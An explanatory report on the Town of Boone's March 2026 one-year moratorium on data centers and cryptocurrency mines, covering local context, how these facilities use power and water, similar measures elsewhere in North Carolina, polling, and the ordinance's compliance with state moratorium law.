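# The one-year moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Boone, North Carolina

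## Boone, data centers and the power to pause development

On March 23, 2026, the Town Council of Boone, North Carolina, voted 5–0 to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt of up to twelve months on accepting or approving applications for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. A data center houses networked computers that store and process data, along with their power and cooling equipment. A cryptocurrency mine is a site where computers run constantly to earn digital currency. Mayor Dalton George, who brought the matter to the council, wanted the town to study the industry and write rules for it before any developer sought approval, according to Watauga Online's *Boone Town Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium 5-0* (2026).

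### The town

Boone is a university town in the Blue Ridge Mountains of western North Carolina. It is the seat of Watauga County and the largest community in the High Country, the local name for the surrounding mountain region. The University of North Carolina System gives the elevation of the Boone campus as 3,333 feet. Boone is the highest town of more than 10,000 people east of the Mississippi.

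About 20,100 people lived in Boone in 2024, according to USAFacts, a site that republishes government statistics. Carolina Demography, a research group at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, reported in *U.S. Census Bureau 2025 City and Town Population Estimates* (2026) that the population fell 0.6% between July 2024 and July 2025. It connected the loss with Hurricane Helene, which destroyed housing across western North Carolina in September 2024 and drove people out. That leaves roughly 20,000 residents on a little over six square miles of land. Carolina Demography expects the populations of the storm-hit towns to recover in the coming years.

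Many of those residents are students. The median age in the 2020 census was 21.6. Appalachian State University's *About App State* lists an enrollment of 21,308 for fall 2026, more than the town's population. That total includes online students and those at a second campus in Hickory.

Visitors are the other large source of income. According to the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a federal agency, Boone began as a sawmill town that also drew people escaping the summer heat, and tourism became a year-round business after skiing arrived in the 1960s. Visitors spent $531.78 million in Watauga County in 2025, up 3.1% from the year before, compared with a 1.3% rise statewide. Visit North Carolina's *Visitor Spending by County* (2026) attributes 2,984 jobs and $19.56 million in local taxes to this spending. The county has about 0.5% of the state's people but receives 1.4% of its visitor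 spending. These figures cover the whole county and include second homes, so Boone's own share is smaller, but they suggest what residents think they could lose if the town becomes noisier or its streams warmer.

Boone's voters elect a mayor and a five-member council. *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026), the town's agenda packet for the March 23 vote, includes February 25 minutes that list George as mayor and Todd Carter, Virginia Roseman, Eric Plaag, Adrian Tait and Anne Pruitt as council members. Carter was mayor pro tem, the member who stands in when the mayor is away. Planning Director Jane Shook and Town Attorney Allison Meade advised the mayor and council on what the town's rules allowed.

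### What data centers and cryptocurrency mines contain

"Data center" is a loose term. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies it to everything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility, a very large data center that a company builds for cloud computing or AI. Both contain servers, which are computers without screens or keyboards, stacked in metal racks and wired to one another and to the internet. A large site also has transformers to lower the voltage from the power line, batteries to supply power in the first moments of an outage, and diesel generators to take over after that. It needs a lot of cooling equipment too, because almost all the electricity that servers use becomes heat.

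A cryptocurrency mine does simpler work than a data center. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no bank to keep its ledger, so computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions. Each machine combines the batch with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed formula, and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it does not, the machine tries another number. The owner of the first machine to succeed collects new bitcoin plus transaction fees. Miners have no shortcut, so their expected income depends on their share of all attempts worldwide. The Bitcoin software resets the target about every two weeks to keep the gap between winners near ten minutes, so adding machines changes who gets the new coins but does not produce more of them overall.

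A cryptocurrency mine needs rows of single-purpose computers, a strong electrical connection and fans. Operators often put the equipment in shipping containers on open ground. A mine needs few workers and no customers nearby.

Data centers and cryptocurrency mines draw power around the clock, while houses and shops use less at night. A mining machine earns nothing when it sits idle, while competing miners keep earning. A data center has users at every hour, and a company that has spent heavily on AI chips loses money whenever they sit unused. Demand still varies somewhat, because cooling takes more power in summer and some miners switch off when electricity gets expensive.

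### Two ways to remove the heat

Evaporative cooling removes heat the way sweat does. Pumps send warm water through a tower or over wet pads, and some of it evaporates into the passing air, carrying heat away. This uses little electricity but a lot of water. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so equipment that used one megawatt all day and shed all its heat by evaporation would lose more than 9,000 gallons. Watauga County staff equate one megawatt, a rate of electricity use, with the use of about 700 homes. The actual water loss varies with the weather and the design, since cool outside air can do part of the cooling for much of the year.

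Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid, which picks up heat at the servers, releases it at a radiator or chiller, and returns. Once the operator has filled the pipes, the loop needs little new water, but it uses more electricity for fans and compressors and usually makes more noise outside the building. Some systems run a closed loop past the servers and then pass the heat to a second circuit that ends in an evaporative tower, which uses water. A town that is promised "closed-loop cooling" therefore also needs to know how the heat leaves the building to judge how much water the site will use.

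### From a server room to a hyperscale site

One or two racks of ordinary servers in a closet draw several kilowatts, about what a few homes use. Hyperscale data centers usually draw 100 megawatts or more. County staff equate 100 megawatts with the use of 70,000 homes, nearly ten times the 7,217 housing units that the 2020 census counted in Boone.

Data centers vary just as widely in how much land they use. In September 2026, the Illinois city of Mattoon adopted a moratorium on data center projects larger than 21,780 square feet, about half an acre. Hyperscale projects can cover hundreds of acres, according to the city's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The news outlet Carolina Public Press reported in June 2026 that Edged Energy plans a 400-acre facility in Rowan County, in the middle of North Carolina. A site of that size would take up about a tenth of the land in Boone.

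Land needs alone make a hyperscale campus inside the town limits look improbable. A single mid-sized building or a few containers of mining machines would be much easier to fit, and even a five-megawatt site would use as much power as 3,500 homes.

### How zoning works in a North Carolina town

A North Carolina town has only the powers that the state legislature, the General Assembly, grants it, and the legislature can narrow or revoke those powers. One of them is zoning, which lets a town draw a map dividing land into districts and write a code listing the uses allowed in each. Boone keeps its zoning and development rules in one document, the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO).

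Some uses are allowed by right, which means the town must approve any plans that meet the written standards, however many neighbors object. Other uses need a special use permit, which a board grants or refuses after hearing evidence. When an unpopular project is a by-right use, the public's only real protection is whatever the standards already require.

A council that dislikes the result of its zoning rules can rezone land or amend the text of the code. Rezoning moves a particular piece of land into a different district, while a text amendment changes the rules for every property in the districts it covers. In Boone, the Planning Commission reviews and comments on a proposed text amendment, and the council votes after a public hearing that the town has advertised in a newspaper.

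Shook told the council in February 2026 that the UDO did not define data centers. Meade explained that they counted as manufacturing, which the town permitted in M-1, its manufacturing district. The category that covered them, "Manufacturing, Other," had standards for visible emissions, odors, electrical disturbance, noise and dust. Those standards suit a plant that assembles or packages goods, but data centers give off little odor or dust, and the standards did not cover the demand for electricity and water that worried residents most. In their report for the March hearing, Town of Boone planners concluded that the category did not "clearly or adequately anticipate or mitigate" the effects of data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The standards already covered noise at least partly, so the gap in the old rules was somewhat narrower than the public debate implied.

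### A moratorium and a ban

A moratorium leaves the code unchanged but stops the town from processing applications for a particular use for a set period. If that period ends before the council adopts new rules, the old ones apply again, and Boone would go back to treating data centers as a form of manufacturing in M-1. With a permanent ban, the council removes the use from the code with no expiration date.

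News reports blurred the difference between a pause and a ban a little. *Town moratorium prevents construction of data centers in Boone for a year*, in the university's student newspaper, The Appalachian, called the measure a "temporary prohibition," which is roughly accurate. WHQR's public radio story, *Boone approves data center development moratorium*, said the ordinance "bans" such development for one year, and that time limit is the main thing distinguishing it from a permanent ban.

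Mayor George went further, telling The Appalachian that the council would keep pursuing both regulations and prohibitions on data centers. Boone's power to prohibit them was doubtful from the start. Meade had advised the council in February that recent state legislation on down-zoning, which includes cutting the uses permitted on a property, kept staff from proposing to remove data centers from M-1. The town could still add standards for them. The moratorium therefore gave the town time to write rules, which would probably have to let developers build if they complied.

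A pause also does little about projects already in progress. Charlotte, the state's largest city, adopted a 150-day moratorium in June 2026 after a campaign against two data centers on its east side, but both projects went ahead because state law prevents local governments from imposing moratoria on active developments. Rowan County's one-year moratorium likewise left out the Edged Energy site, where work had begun. A moratorium therefore often comes too late for opponents of a particular data center, and is more useful to a town like Boone that has not yet had to deal with one.

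### Why demand for sites rose

Data centers are as old as electronic computing, and Google built a large one in Lenoir, in Caldwell County, which borders Watauga, in 2007, long before the current boom. AI has since increased the demand for computing. To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and the finished model needs more computing for each answer it produces. As more people and businesses used these models, companies needed more data centers, and developers looked for land near a large supply of electricity.

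By June 2026 at least 93 data centers were operating in North Carolina, and developers had announced more than 20 new projects since the start of 2025, according to Carolina Public Press. Google announced a $1 billion expansion at Lenoir in 2026. These totals date from about three months after Boone's vote, so the March figures may have been slightly lower. The count does not separate small sites from hyperscale ones.

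Dozens of local governments in North Carolina adopted moratoria in the first half of 2026, including some where no developer had proposed a data center. Hillsborough, a town of just under 10,000 people near the Research Triangle, had received no requests for new data centers, and nobody spoke at its public hearing, but Mayor Mark Bell said its water and sewer systems could not support a hyperscale site. In Boiling Spring Lakes, on the coast, town manager Gordon Hargrove said the main reason for a year-long pause was that the town's ordinances did not address data centers. George gave WHQR a similar explanation for Boone's vote in March, saying the town was "just trying to get ahead of it."

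## How the measure reached a vote, from the first crypto mine rules to March 23, 2026

Boone's vote came four years after local governments in the western mountains began restricting cryptocurrency mines, and the first big complaint was noise. Companies had opened mines around Murphy in Cherokee County, at the state's western tip, and by 2022 neighbors had drawn national attention to one of them. Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high-tech* reported that they objected to its heavy electricity use, its few lasting jobs and a low hum like "a jet that never leaves." Many also felt that outside operators took most of the money and left the county with the burdens. Mountain Xpress' *Buncombe sets hearing to block crypto mines* reported that the county had at least three mines by April 2023. By then, Cherokee's commissioners were considering a noise ordinance and had asked state legislators to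 ban the mines.

### Crypto mines in the western counties, 2022–2024

Neighboring Clay County acted first. Its commissioners had watched Cherokee's trouble with noise, power and waste, and on February 3, 2022 they adopted a temporary halt on new mines. The halt could run until August 5, according to Clay County Progress' *Crypto mining put on hold in Clay County*. On August 4 the commissioners banned commercial mines outright. Long reported in *Facilities considered detrimental to county's way of life* that nobody objected at the hearing, although Commissioner Randy Nichols said he did not like telling people what to do on their own land. Residents may still mine at home if their equipment needs no permit. When one resident worried that a home miner could quietly grow into a business, the building inspector answered that going from 200 to 400 amps of household power requires a county permit,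 which would trigger the ban.

Buncombe County, which contains Asheville, followed in 2023. Commissioner Terri Wells had heard about Murphy and took the matter to county staff. Planning Director Nathan Pennington told the board that the county's zoning did not define cryptocurrency mining, a gap much like the one in Boone's code. He was less sure that any mining company wanted to come, since such companies usually look for flat, cheap land and Buncombe has little of it. The commissioners approved a one-year halt anyway on May 2. The county's notice, *Commissioners Approve Moratorium on Crypto Mining, Adjust Juneteenth Holiday, & More*, gave energy use, electronic waste, pollution and noise as the reasons. After the board extended the halt in 2024, Pennington still held that view. "I think the land costs keep us from seeing proliferation issues," he said, according to 828newsNOW. Boone is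 also short of flat land, so it is similarly unclear whether mining companies would want to come there.

Haywood County, west of Buncombe, adopted permanent rules without first passing a moratorium. Its commissioners began studying the issue in early 2023, before any large mine had arrived, because of what they had seen in other mountain counties. By late 2023, local governments there were also answering inquiries from the industry, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*. On November 1, 2023, the county tightened its high-impact development ordinance, with strict limits on water and energy use and rules on setbacks, buffers and screening.

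Two weeks later Waynesville, the county seat, banned cryptocurrency mines in every zoning district and confined data centers to commercial and industrial ones. Alderman Anthony Sutton, who has a technology background, said a data center "would take up electricity we do not have, water we do not have." The town's planners had looked to neighboring counties, giving their planning board a reading list of those counties' measures with links to Buncombe's moratorium and Henderson County's minutes. Boone could not simply copy Waynesville's ban in 2026 because of Town Attorney Allison Meade's advice on down-zoning.

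Six western counties tried temporary halts on cryptocurrency mines in these years. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker of such measures, has followed most of them until they ended.

| County | Start of the halt | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | February 3, 2022 | Up to six months | Ban on commercial mines |
| Henderson | May 1, 2023 | 60 days | Mines need a special use permit and must meet noise and setback standards |
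| Buncombe | May 2, 2023 | One year, then an extension into 2025 | Planners proposed rules for mines and data centers |
| Madison | June 13, 2023 | One year | Apparently no replacement |
| Cherokee | October 2, 2023 | One year | No replacement |
| McDowell | Before January 2024 | Unclear | Ban on mines, except at home |

The two lapsed moratoriums are the most relevant to Boone. Cherokee County had the worst problem and the strongest reason to follow through, but it let its moratorium expire. In January 2026 Commissioner Ben Adams asked the board to renew it and add AI data centers, and the board did not act. By then the mine at Marble, near Murphy, had switched from cryptocurrency to AI computing. That switch explains why later ordinances, including Boone's, cover both mines and data centers, since a rule limited to cryptocurrency would not apply to an operator who made the same change.

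### From mines to data centers: Clay, Brevard and Canton

By 2026 AI had replaced Bitcoin as the main worry. Clay County again acted early. On January 8 its commissioners unanimously banned commercial data centers with a peak demand of two megawatts or more, roughly what 1,400 homes use. Government facilities and a business's own internal computers are exempt. Long wrote in *Board takes step to prohibit these kinds of commercial projects* that Clay was believed to be the first county in the state with such an ordinance. One resident at the hearing thanked the board for its 2022 ban on crypto mines and called AI data centers "even worse" in scale and intensity.

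Brevard, a small city south of Asheville, adopted a 90-day moratorium on March 16, a week before Boone. Developers had inquired there before, but city officials knew of no active project. They were mainly concerned that the city had no standards for large, noisy buildings that use a lot of power and water.

Some accounts give both places an earlier date. WFAE's *Swain County joins the list of WNC communities considering a temporary ban*, a public radio report from shortly after Boone's vote, said that Clay and Brevard had each passed a moratorium "last September." The local newspaper's account of the January meeting rules out that date for Clay, whose measure was a permanent ban rather than a moratorium. A presentation from the City of Charlotte (2026) and the tracker both date Brevard's measure to March 2026.

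Mayor Dalton George gave Boone's council the example of Canton, a Haywood County town built around a paper mill. The mill closed in 2023, and the town lost more than 1,000 jobs and a large share of its tax revenue. The 185-acre site still had most of what a data center developer looks for, including gas lines, fast internet, interstate access, heavy electrical equipment and plenty of water and sewer capacity. Several companies contacted community leaders about using it, according to WUNC (2026).

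Residents learned partly by accident that someone was planning a data center for the mill site. A Duke Energy employee mentioned it at a social event to Tom Tomaka, who had spent 25 years at IBM. Tomaka began talking to others in December 2025. Chelsea White-Hoglen, an organizer from Waynesville, helped set up a group chat and then two teach-ins, one in person and one online, which drew more than 100 people in total. On January 22 the board called a public hearing by resolution (Town of Canton, 2026).

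The hearing took place on February 11 in a temporary building with a legal capacity of 49. More than 100 other people lined up outside in the cold, and officials let them in one at a time as speakers left. Nearly four dozen people spoke over two hours. Tabbitha Ross, a farmer, recalled that the mill's demand for water had sometimes interrupted the town's supply, and asked how a data center would get enough water, according to WFAE's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026). Randall Barnes of Waynesville estimated that even a 100-megawatt facility would employ only about 45 people. Anthony Rickman, a former mill worker, wanted light industry that would bring jobs.

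Only two speakers really opposed the moratorium, a mother and her son. Jared Black, a union electrician at a Facebook data center in Forest City, disputed the claim that data centers employ almost nobody, saying, "When I get there in the morning, the parking lot's pretty full." His mother, Robin Black, an accountant, doubted that land polluted for decades would ever suit housing, and wanted a big new water customer so that the town would not have to raise everyone's rates again. The crowd treated them with respect. The board then voted unanimously for a twelve-month moratorium. Mayor Zeb Smathers conceded that data centers could bring some jobs and enlarge the tax base, but called them "dangerous, unpredictable, and disruptive."

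Canton was an awkward model for Boone because its board was deciding about a well-known 185-acre mill site, while Boone's council had no comparable site to consider. Companies had been asking about the Canton land, and the mill's owner, Eric Spirtas, was in early talks with several parties about future uses, though he would not discuss any particular one.

### Stokes, Forsyth and Apex

Farther east, developers had already filed plans for data centers. The largest was in Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, where Engineered Land Solutions wanted to build on 1,844 acres near the town of Walnut Cove. In January 2026 the county commissioners overruled their planning board and approved the rezoning 3–2. More than 100 people crowded into the meeting room, and about 100 more protested outside. Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning* reported that Commissioner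 Keith Wood had not been keen on the project but decided to support it after hearing a Fox Business commentator say that a county refusing a data center was committing economic suicide.

The company had promised 250 to 500 jobs and $20 million to $40 million a year in tax revenue. When the commissioners voted, the company had not presented a detailed site plan, named a tenant or explained how it reached those figures. In March, more than a dozen property owners and two environmental groups sued to overturn the rezoning. They alleged, among other things, that the county had failed to notify all the affected landowners. The commissioners had also voted to allow data centers by right on a dozen other properties, as Boone already allowed them in M-1.

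In neighboring Forsyth County, a developer sought a rezoning near the town of Rural Hall. The town council unanimously passed a resolution against it, but the decision belonged to the county. When residents asked in April why the town had not adopted a moratorium, Mayor Terry Bennett replied that it "does not have the legal authority" to adopt or enforce one, according to WFAE (2026). Boone was in a stronger position because its council writes the rules for land in its jurisdiction, though not for sites just outside it.

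In Apex, a suburb of Raleigh, residents fought a proposal connected with Natelli Investments until the developer withdrew it. The town council then imposed a twelve-month moratorium on April 14, three weeks after Boone's vote, as Hennie reported for the Fayetteville news outlet CityView. The Apex moratorium came too late to be a precedent for Boone's, but the fight there was in the news during the same few months. Laissle's *Boone to weigh temporary ban on data centers*, a preview of Boone's hearing for the regional public radio station WFDD, connected the Apex fight with the Stokes and Forsyth proposals. The minutes of Boone's own discussion mention only Canton.

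### The council meeting of February 25

That discussion took place at a regular meeting on Wednesday, February 25, two weeks after Canton's vote, according to minutes the Town of Boone reprinted in its packet for the March hearing. WataugaOnline's *Boone Town Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a local news article, gives an almost identical account but dates it to March 11. The minutes are the better source, and the later date is unlikely because the town's first newspaper notice of the March 23 hearing appeared on March 11, so the council must have asked for the hearing before then.

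Two people spoke about data centers during public comment, and both supported a moratorium. Hannah Woodburn of MountainTrue, an environmental nonprofit based in Asheville, objected to how much power and water data centers use. Alex Edgerton, a Boone resident, feared that with the town still dealing with the effects of Hurricane Helene, a data center would strain limited water supplies and perhaps displace residents. Andy Hill, also of MountainTrue, had signed up to speak but was absent when his turn came.

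When the council later reached the item, George said he wanted the town to be proactive, cited Canton, and invited Hill to speak. Hill spoke longer this time, telling the council that data centers bring no direct benefit to the local community and offering MountainTrue's help in evaluating their effects and writing regulations.

Council member Eric Plaag was worried about the amount of farmland that had gone to other uses in recent years, which is more of a problem in places like Stokes County than inside Boone. He also understood that some data centers use coolants instead of water, and asked what happens to those coolants when they wear out. Hill answered that operators often mix these chemicals with water, and that the chemicals can pollute groundwater and eventually reach streams. He said chemical cooling was neither fiscally nor environmentally sustainable. He added that data centers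 can discharge very hot water, which could harm fish, tourism and the local brewing industry.

The council heard its technical evidence from one advocacy group, and nobody at the meeting was in a position to challenge the group's strong claims. The minutes record no figure for how much electricity or water Boone had to spare, although the town's public works director, Todd Moody, was present. No developer or power company spoke. That is normal enough for a first discussion, and the motion that followed was only to begin research.

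Virginia Roseman asked whether the town could adopt a moratorium longer than Canton's twelve months. George said he would support one year, and the council did not pursue a longer one. Planning Director Jane Shook said a moratorium would leave time for study, drafting and the required hearing. Meade's advice ruled out proposing a ban in M-1.

Plaag moved that staff research and prepare a one-year moratorium, with a hearing tentatively set for March 23. Roseman seconded, and the motion passed unanimously. Anne Pruitt asked whether anyone had talked to Watauga County. George replied that the county had been looking at related infrastructure questions and would probably act if Boone did. The minutes record no remarks on the subject by Todd Carter, who attended remotely, or Adrian Tait.

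### MountainTrue's campaign

MountainTrue had worked on this issue for years. When Cherokee County adopted its moratorium in October 2023, the group's western regional director, Callie Moore, praised the decision, the Cherokee Scout reported. On the day of Canton's hearing, MountainTrue (2026) published a letter of support written with the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers soon helped represent the residents suing Stokes County. MountainTrue's deputy director of strategy, Karim Olaechea, read from the letter at the meeting and spoke about the Pigeon River's recovery since the mill closed.

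The week before Boone's March 23 hearing, MountainTrue's *Take Action* (2026) asked "High Country neighbors" to write to town officials and attend. Its slogan was "It's Now, or Forever." It warned of drained water tables, a strained grid, higher electricity bills, constant noise and diesel fumes, with few permanent jobs in return. It also predicted that the buildings would be obsolete within 10 to 15 years.

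Some of this, such as the mention of data centers that need "hundreds of megawatts," described a much larger project than Boone was likely to get. The slogan was also exaggerated, because the council was considering a twelve-month pause and had no application to reject. But there was a real reason to act quickly, since a developer who applied before the pause might have kept the right to build under the old rules.

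Boone's comprehensive plan, Boone Next, adopted in 2025, commits the town to cutting emissions. MountainTrue's best local argument was that a data center drawing that much power, much of it from fossil fuels, would contradict the plan. Town planners made a similar connection in their report.

### The staff report

Shook's department had less than a month to prepare the case for a moratorium. Its only outside source on the effects of data centers was "The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence," an article in the October 2025 issue of *Zoning Practice*, a publication of the American Planning Association. Staff took from it a list of physical effects that a zoning code might address: electricity, heat, water and cooling, noise, fiber and connectivity, and compatibility with nearby land uses. They also took guidance on how a community can start to study data centers and write performance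 standards, which limit what a building does to its surroundings, such as how loud it may be at the property line.

The planners' list of concerns overlaps with the article's, but adds hazardous materials, electronic waste and the disposal of liquid coolants, which Plaag had asked about in February. The planners also asked how such buildings would fit Boone's topography. Gates County, in the northeastern corner of the state, had cited many of the same concerns, including electronic waste, in its moratorium a few months earlier, so Boone may have borrowed some of the wording.

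Most of the remaining argument came from plans the town had already adopted. The report quotes a policy in Boone Next on becoming a carbon neutral town, and the town's climate action plan, which attributes 38% of the community's greenhouse gas emissions to energy use in homes and commercial buildings. One large new data center or cryptocurrency mine could undo much of the work to cut emissions from other buildings.

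The report did not estimate how big a data center Boone's grid or water system could support, or identify which M-1 parcels a developer might want. The council would have needed that information to decide on a ban, but it was less important for a pause, since the planners were asking for time to find out. The report therefore gave the council a general description of the industry to vote on, and very little about Boone beyond the town's goals and the gap in its code.

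### The hearing and vote of March 23

The council met at 5 p.m. on Monday, March 23, for a special meeting solely on the moratorium. Nearly 100 residents came, according to several news reports. That figure seems to come from Mayor George, because The Appalachian attributed it to a post on his Instagram account. WHQR independently described a capacity crowd that cheered the decision.

People spoke at the meeting, and MountainTrue later thanked the community members who had filled the room "to voice their concerns." Of those present, the reports by WHQR, The Appalachian and Watauga Online quote or paraphrase only George, and none mentions a speaker against the moratorium. The Appalachian noted that supporters of data centers point to growth and jobs, but it named no local supporter, and George told the paper that the economic benefit was "overstated." The council passed the measure 5–0. George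 credited MountainTrue, Watauga Riverkeeper and Upper New River Keeper with supporting the effort.

As far as the public record shows, no developer had approached Boone. The minutes and the staff report mention no application or inquiry, and the statewide tracker listed no project in the town at the end of April. Other governments in the same position usually said what had alarmed them. Swain County cited an email from Paces Technologies asking about zoning, and Kings Mountain, west of Charlotte, cited a run of inquiries from developers. George spoke only of getting ahead of the industry, and a mayor seeking support for a moratorium would have had good reason to mention a developer if there had been one. A company could still have talked privately with a landowner, as in Canton, where residents learned of such a conversation from a chance remark at a party.

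### How far the crowd spoke for the town

After the vote, George told WHQR that local government ought to "represent what most of your folks feel," and added, "that's what we saw tonight." But the turnout was poor evidence of what most residents felt. The nearly 100 people who attended equaled about half of one percent of Boone's population, and some may not have lived in town, since an advocacy group had urged supporters across the High Country to come.

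Opponents also have good reasons to stay away from such meetings. At Swain County's hearing a week later, a single speaker cautioned against rejecting something "before we even understand what it is," and the audience booed and hissed. In Clyde, a small town near Canton, the mayor asked in April whether anyone present favored data centers. No one stepped forward, though anyone who did would have needed some courage. A packed hearing shows that a number of people care a great deal, which a council should know, but it is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

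Polls are better evidence here, and they mostly support George. Gallup surveyed Americans from March 2 to 18, ending five days before Boone's vote. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. In the South, opposition was 75%. Opposition to a nuclear power plant was lower, at 53%. The council could not have known these results when it voted, because Gallup published them on May 13, according to The Washington Times (2026).

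Young people do not seem to like data centers more than their parents do, which matters when applying national figures to a college town with a median age under 22. Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age, or between cities and rural areas. When the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in June and July, 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, the most of any age group (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Using AI made almost no difference, with 60% of heavy users opposed, compared with 64% of people who had not used it in the past month.

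Elon University surveyed 800 North Carolina adults from March 13 to 20, the week before the vote. It found that 44% opposed a large data center in their community, 24% supported one and 32% were unsure (Elon University Poll, *Elon Poll*, 2026). The share opposed was well below Gallup's 71% and was not a majority.

The gap probably has a lot to do with how the pollsters asked. In Gallup's poll, 98% of respondents were either for or against, while Elon's respondents could say they were unsure, and nearly a third did. The Annenberg survey also had a middle option, and its February and March round found 49% opposed, much closer to Elon's result. Gallup also asked about data centers for AI, and many people dislike AI itself. The question in Elon University Poll's *Survey of North Carolina Adults* (2026) described "large buildings that contain computers and their infrastructure" and did not mention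 AI. Elon also drew its sample from an online panel of volunteers, weighted to match the state's population, which is less reliable than random selection.

About 65% of Elon's respondents who had an opinion were opposed. Nobody polled Boone itself, but based on Elon's poll, George was probably right about residents who had an opinion and may have been wrong about residents as a whole.

None of these pollsters asked about a moratorium, either. Someone who is unsure about data centers could easily support a year of study, so the council's decision may be more popular than the polls suggest. But some people who would hate to live beside a data center also dislike the government telling landowners what they can build, as Nichols did in Clay County even while voting for a ban. Setting conditions on data centers may be more popular than refusing them. WSOC-TV's *Poll* reported a Carolina Journal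 poll in which more than 78% of likely North Carolina voters wanted data centers to generate their own power and only about 10% were opposed.

Public opinion then moved closer to George's position. In the Elon University Poll's late July survey, opposition in North Carolina had risen to 53% and support had fallen to 20%, with 27% unsure. National opposition rose similarly in the Annenberg survey, from 49% to 61%, while views of AI in general barely changed.

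## What the ordinance says and what state law requires of it

The ordinance that the council adopted on March 23 is about two pages long. The only public copy appears to be the draft in the Town of Boone packet for that evening, which has no signatures or ordinance number. The draft misspells the town's name once, as "Bone," and has two sections numbered 4, though staff may have corrected these errors before Mayor George signed the ordinance. Watauga Online described the adopted measure in much the same terms and mentioned no amendment, so the final text is probably the same on everything important.

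### The terms of the pause

The draft starts with the town's reasons, which repeat the staff report's concerns, from power demand to liquid coolants, without adding any figures. It then includes a finding that the UDO does "not address these specific concerns," which is slightly overstated for noise.

The main clause forbids the town to "accept or approve any application" to establish, construct or erect a cryptocurrency mining facility, data processing facility, data center "or similar use." Under state law, the date of an application can decide which rules apply to a project, so the ban on accepting applications prevents developers from filing during the moratorium to have their projects reviewed under the old rules.

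That clause does not mention expanding an existing site. Gates County's planners worked from very similar wording, but the county's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* also barred "alteration, or expansion." Someone already running a small data center in Boone could argue that the moratorium does not stop them from enlarging it.

The pause applies to all property in the town's jurisdiction, which ends at the town limits. Many North Carolina towns also zone a ring of land outside their limits, but the General Assembly took that power from Boone in a 2014 law, which the state Supreme Court upheld in 2016.

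The moratorium ends on March 22, 2027, or earlier if the council adopts new rules. One clause in the draft describes those rules as "new zoning regulations," which read literally could include a new parking rule. A later clause refers to a text amendment with standards for data centers and cryptocurrency mining, which is clearly what the town meant.

The draft also sets out a schedule in numbered months. Counting from March 23, they correspond roughly to these dates:

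| Months | Approximate dates | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | March 23 to June 22, 2026 | Study power, noise, water, heat, waste and land use |
| 3–6 | To September 22, 2026 | Draft a text amendment with standards for these uses |
| 6–10 | To January 22, 2027 | Hold at least one public workshop with the council and Planning Commission |
| 11–12 | January 23 to March 22, 2027 | Hold a public hearing, get the commission's comments and vote |

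The town promised only to "endeavor" to follow this "general schedule." The hearing, the Planning Commission's review and the council's vote all fall in the final two months, which leaves little time for delays. If the commission wanted major changes, staff would have only a few weeks to make them.

Every stage concerns standards for data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and none mentions prohibiting them. This is more consistent with Town Attorney Allison Meade's advice on down-zoning than with George's public remarks about "prohibitions."

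Gates County's schedule is almost the same as Boone's, with study in months 1–4, drafting in months 4–6 and workshops in months 6–10. But Gates also committed its staff to consult local utility providers and the UNC School of Government, which trains and advises local officials. Boone's schedule names no outside expert, which is strange because the town is worried mainly about power and water. Its staff are still free to consult the utilities.

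### The state's conditions

Before 2005, no state law gave North Carolina towns general authority to halt development, though courts mostly assumed they had it. Disputes were often about procedure. *Development Moratoria* (Owens, 2009) describes how courts struck down pauses aimed at quarries and heavy industry in Iredell and Rutherford counties because officials had skipped the notices and hearings that zoning changes require. The legislature then wrote the power and its limits into law, and the current version is the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*.

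The statute lets local governments pause any development approval, but not to write new rules for housing. The pause must be reasonable in length and no longer than the town needs to resolve the problem behind it. The procedure depends on the length. For a pause of 60 days or less, the governing board must hold one hearing and publish one newspaper notice at least seven days beforehand. Hillsborough's first pause lasted the full 60 days, from May 28 to July 27, 2026 (Town of Hillsborough, 2026).

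A moratorium of 61 days or more requires notices in two successive weeks, the first of them 10 to 25 days before the hearing. Boone published its notices in the Watauga Democrat on March 11 and March 18. By the legal method of counting, the first ran 12 days before the hearing, so the town met this requirement.

An ordinance must also contain four written statements, and here Boone's draft is uneven.

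**The problem and the alternatives.** A town must describe the problem, list the alternatives to a moratorium that it considered and explain why they were inadequate. Boone's description of the problem is general but probably sufficient. Its discussion of alternatives is thin, naming only reliance on existing rules and approval processes, which amounts to doing nothing. The council could have gone straight to permanent rules, as Haywood County did in 2023, or paused only large projects. Gates County also considered and rejected "on-the-spot zoning amendments," and named the standards it lacked, such as noise limits, setbacks and utility capacity requirements. A similar sentence in Boone's ordinance would have put the town in a safer position.

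**The approvals covered.** A town must identify the approvals it is pausing and explain how stopping them will help. Gates County listed several, including special use permits, rezonings and building permits. Boone's draft uses only the phrase "any application." That probably covers everything necessary, because the North Carolina General Assembly's *Local Planning and Development Regulation* defines a development approval broadly enough to include zoning permits, site plans and building permits. Boone's explanation, that the pause gives staff and the Planning Commission time to study the subject and write rules, is clear enough.

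State law requires a town to give an end date for a moratorium and explain why it needs that much time. Boone gave a date, but its whole explanation is that the duration "is reasonably necessary to address the identified problems." Gates County used the same sentence. This wording repeats the legal test without giving a reason, so Boone would have to rely on the schedule to show why the work takes a year.

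State law requires a town to list what it will do during a moratorium, and when. This plan is the best part of Boone's draft because each stage leads to the next and the last ends in a vote, although the word "endeavor" weakens the town's commitment.

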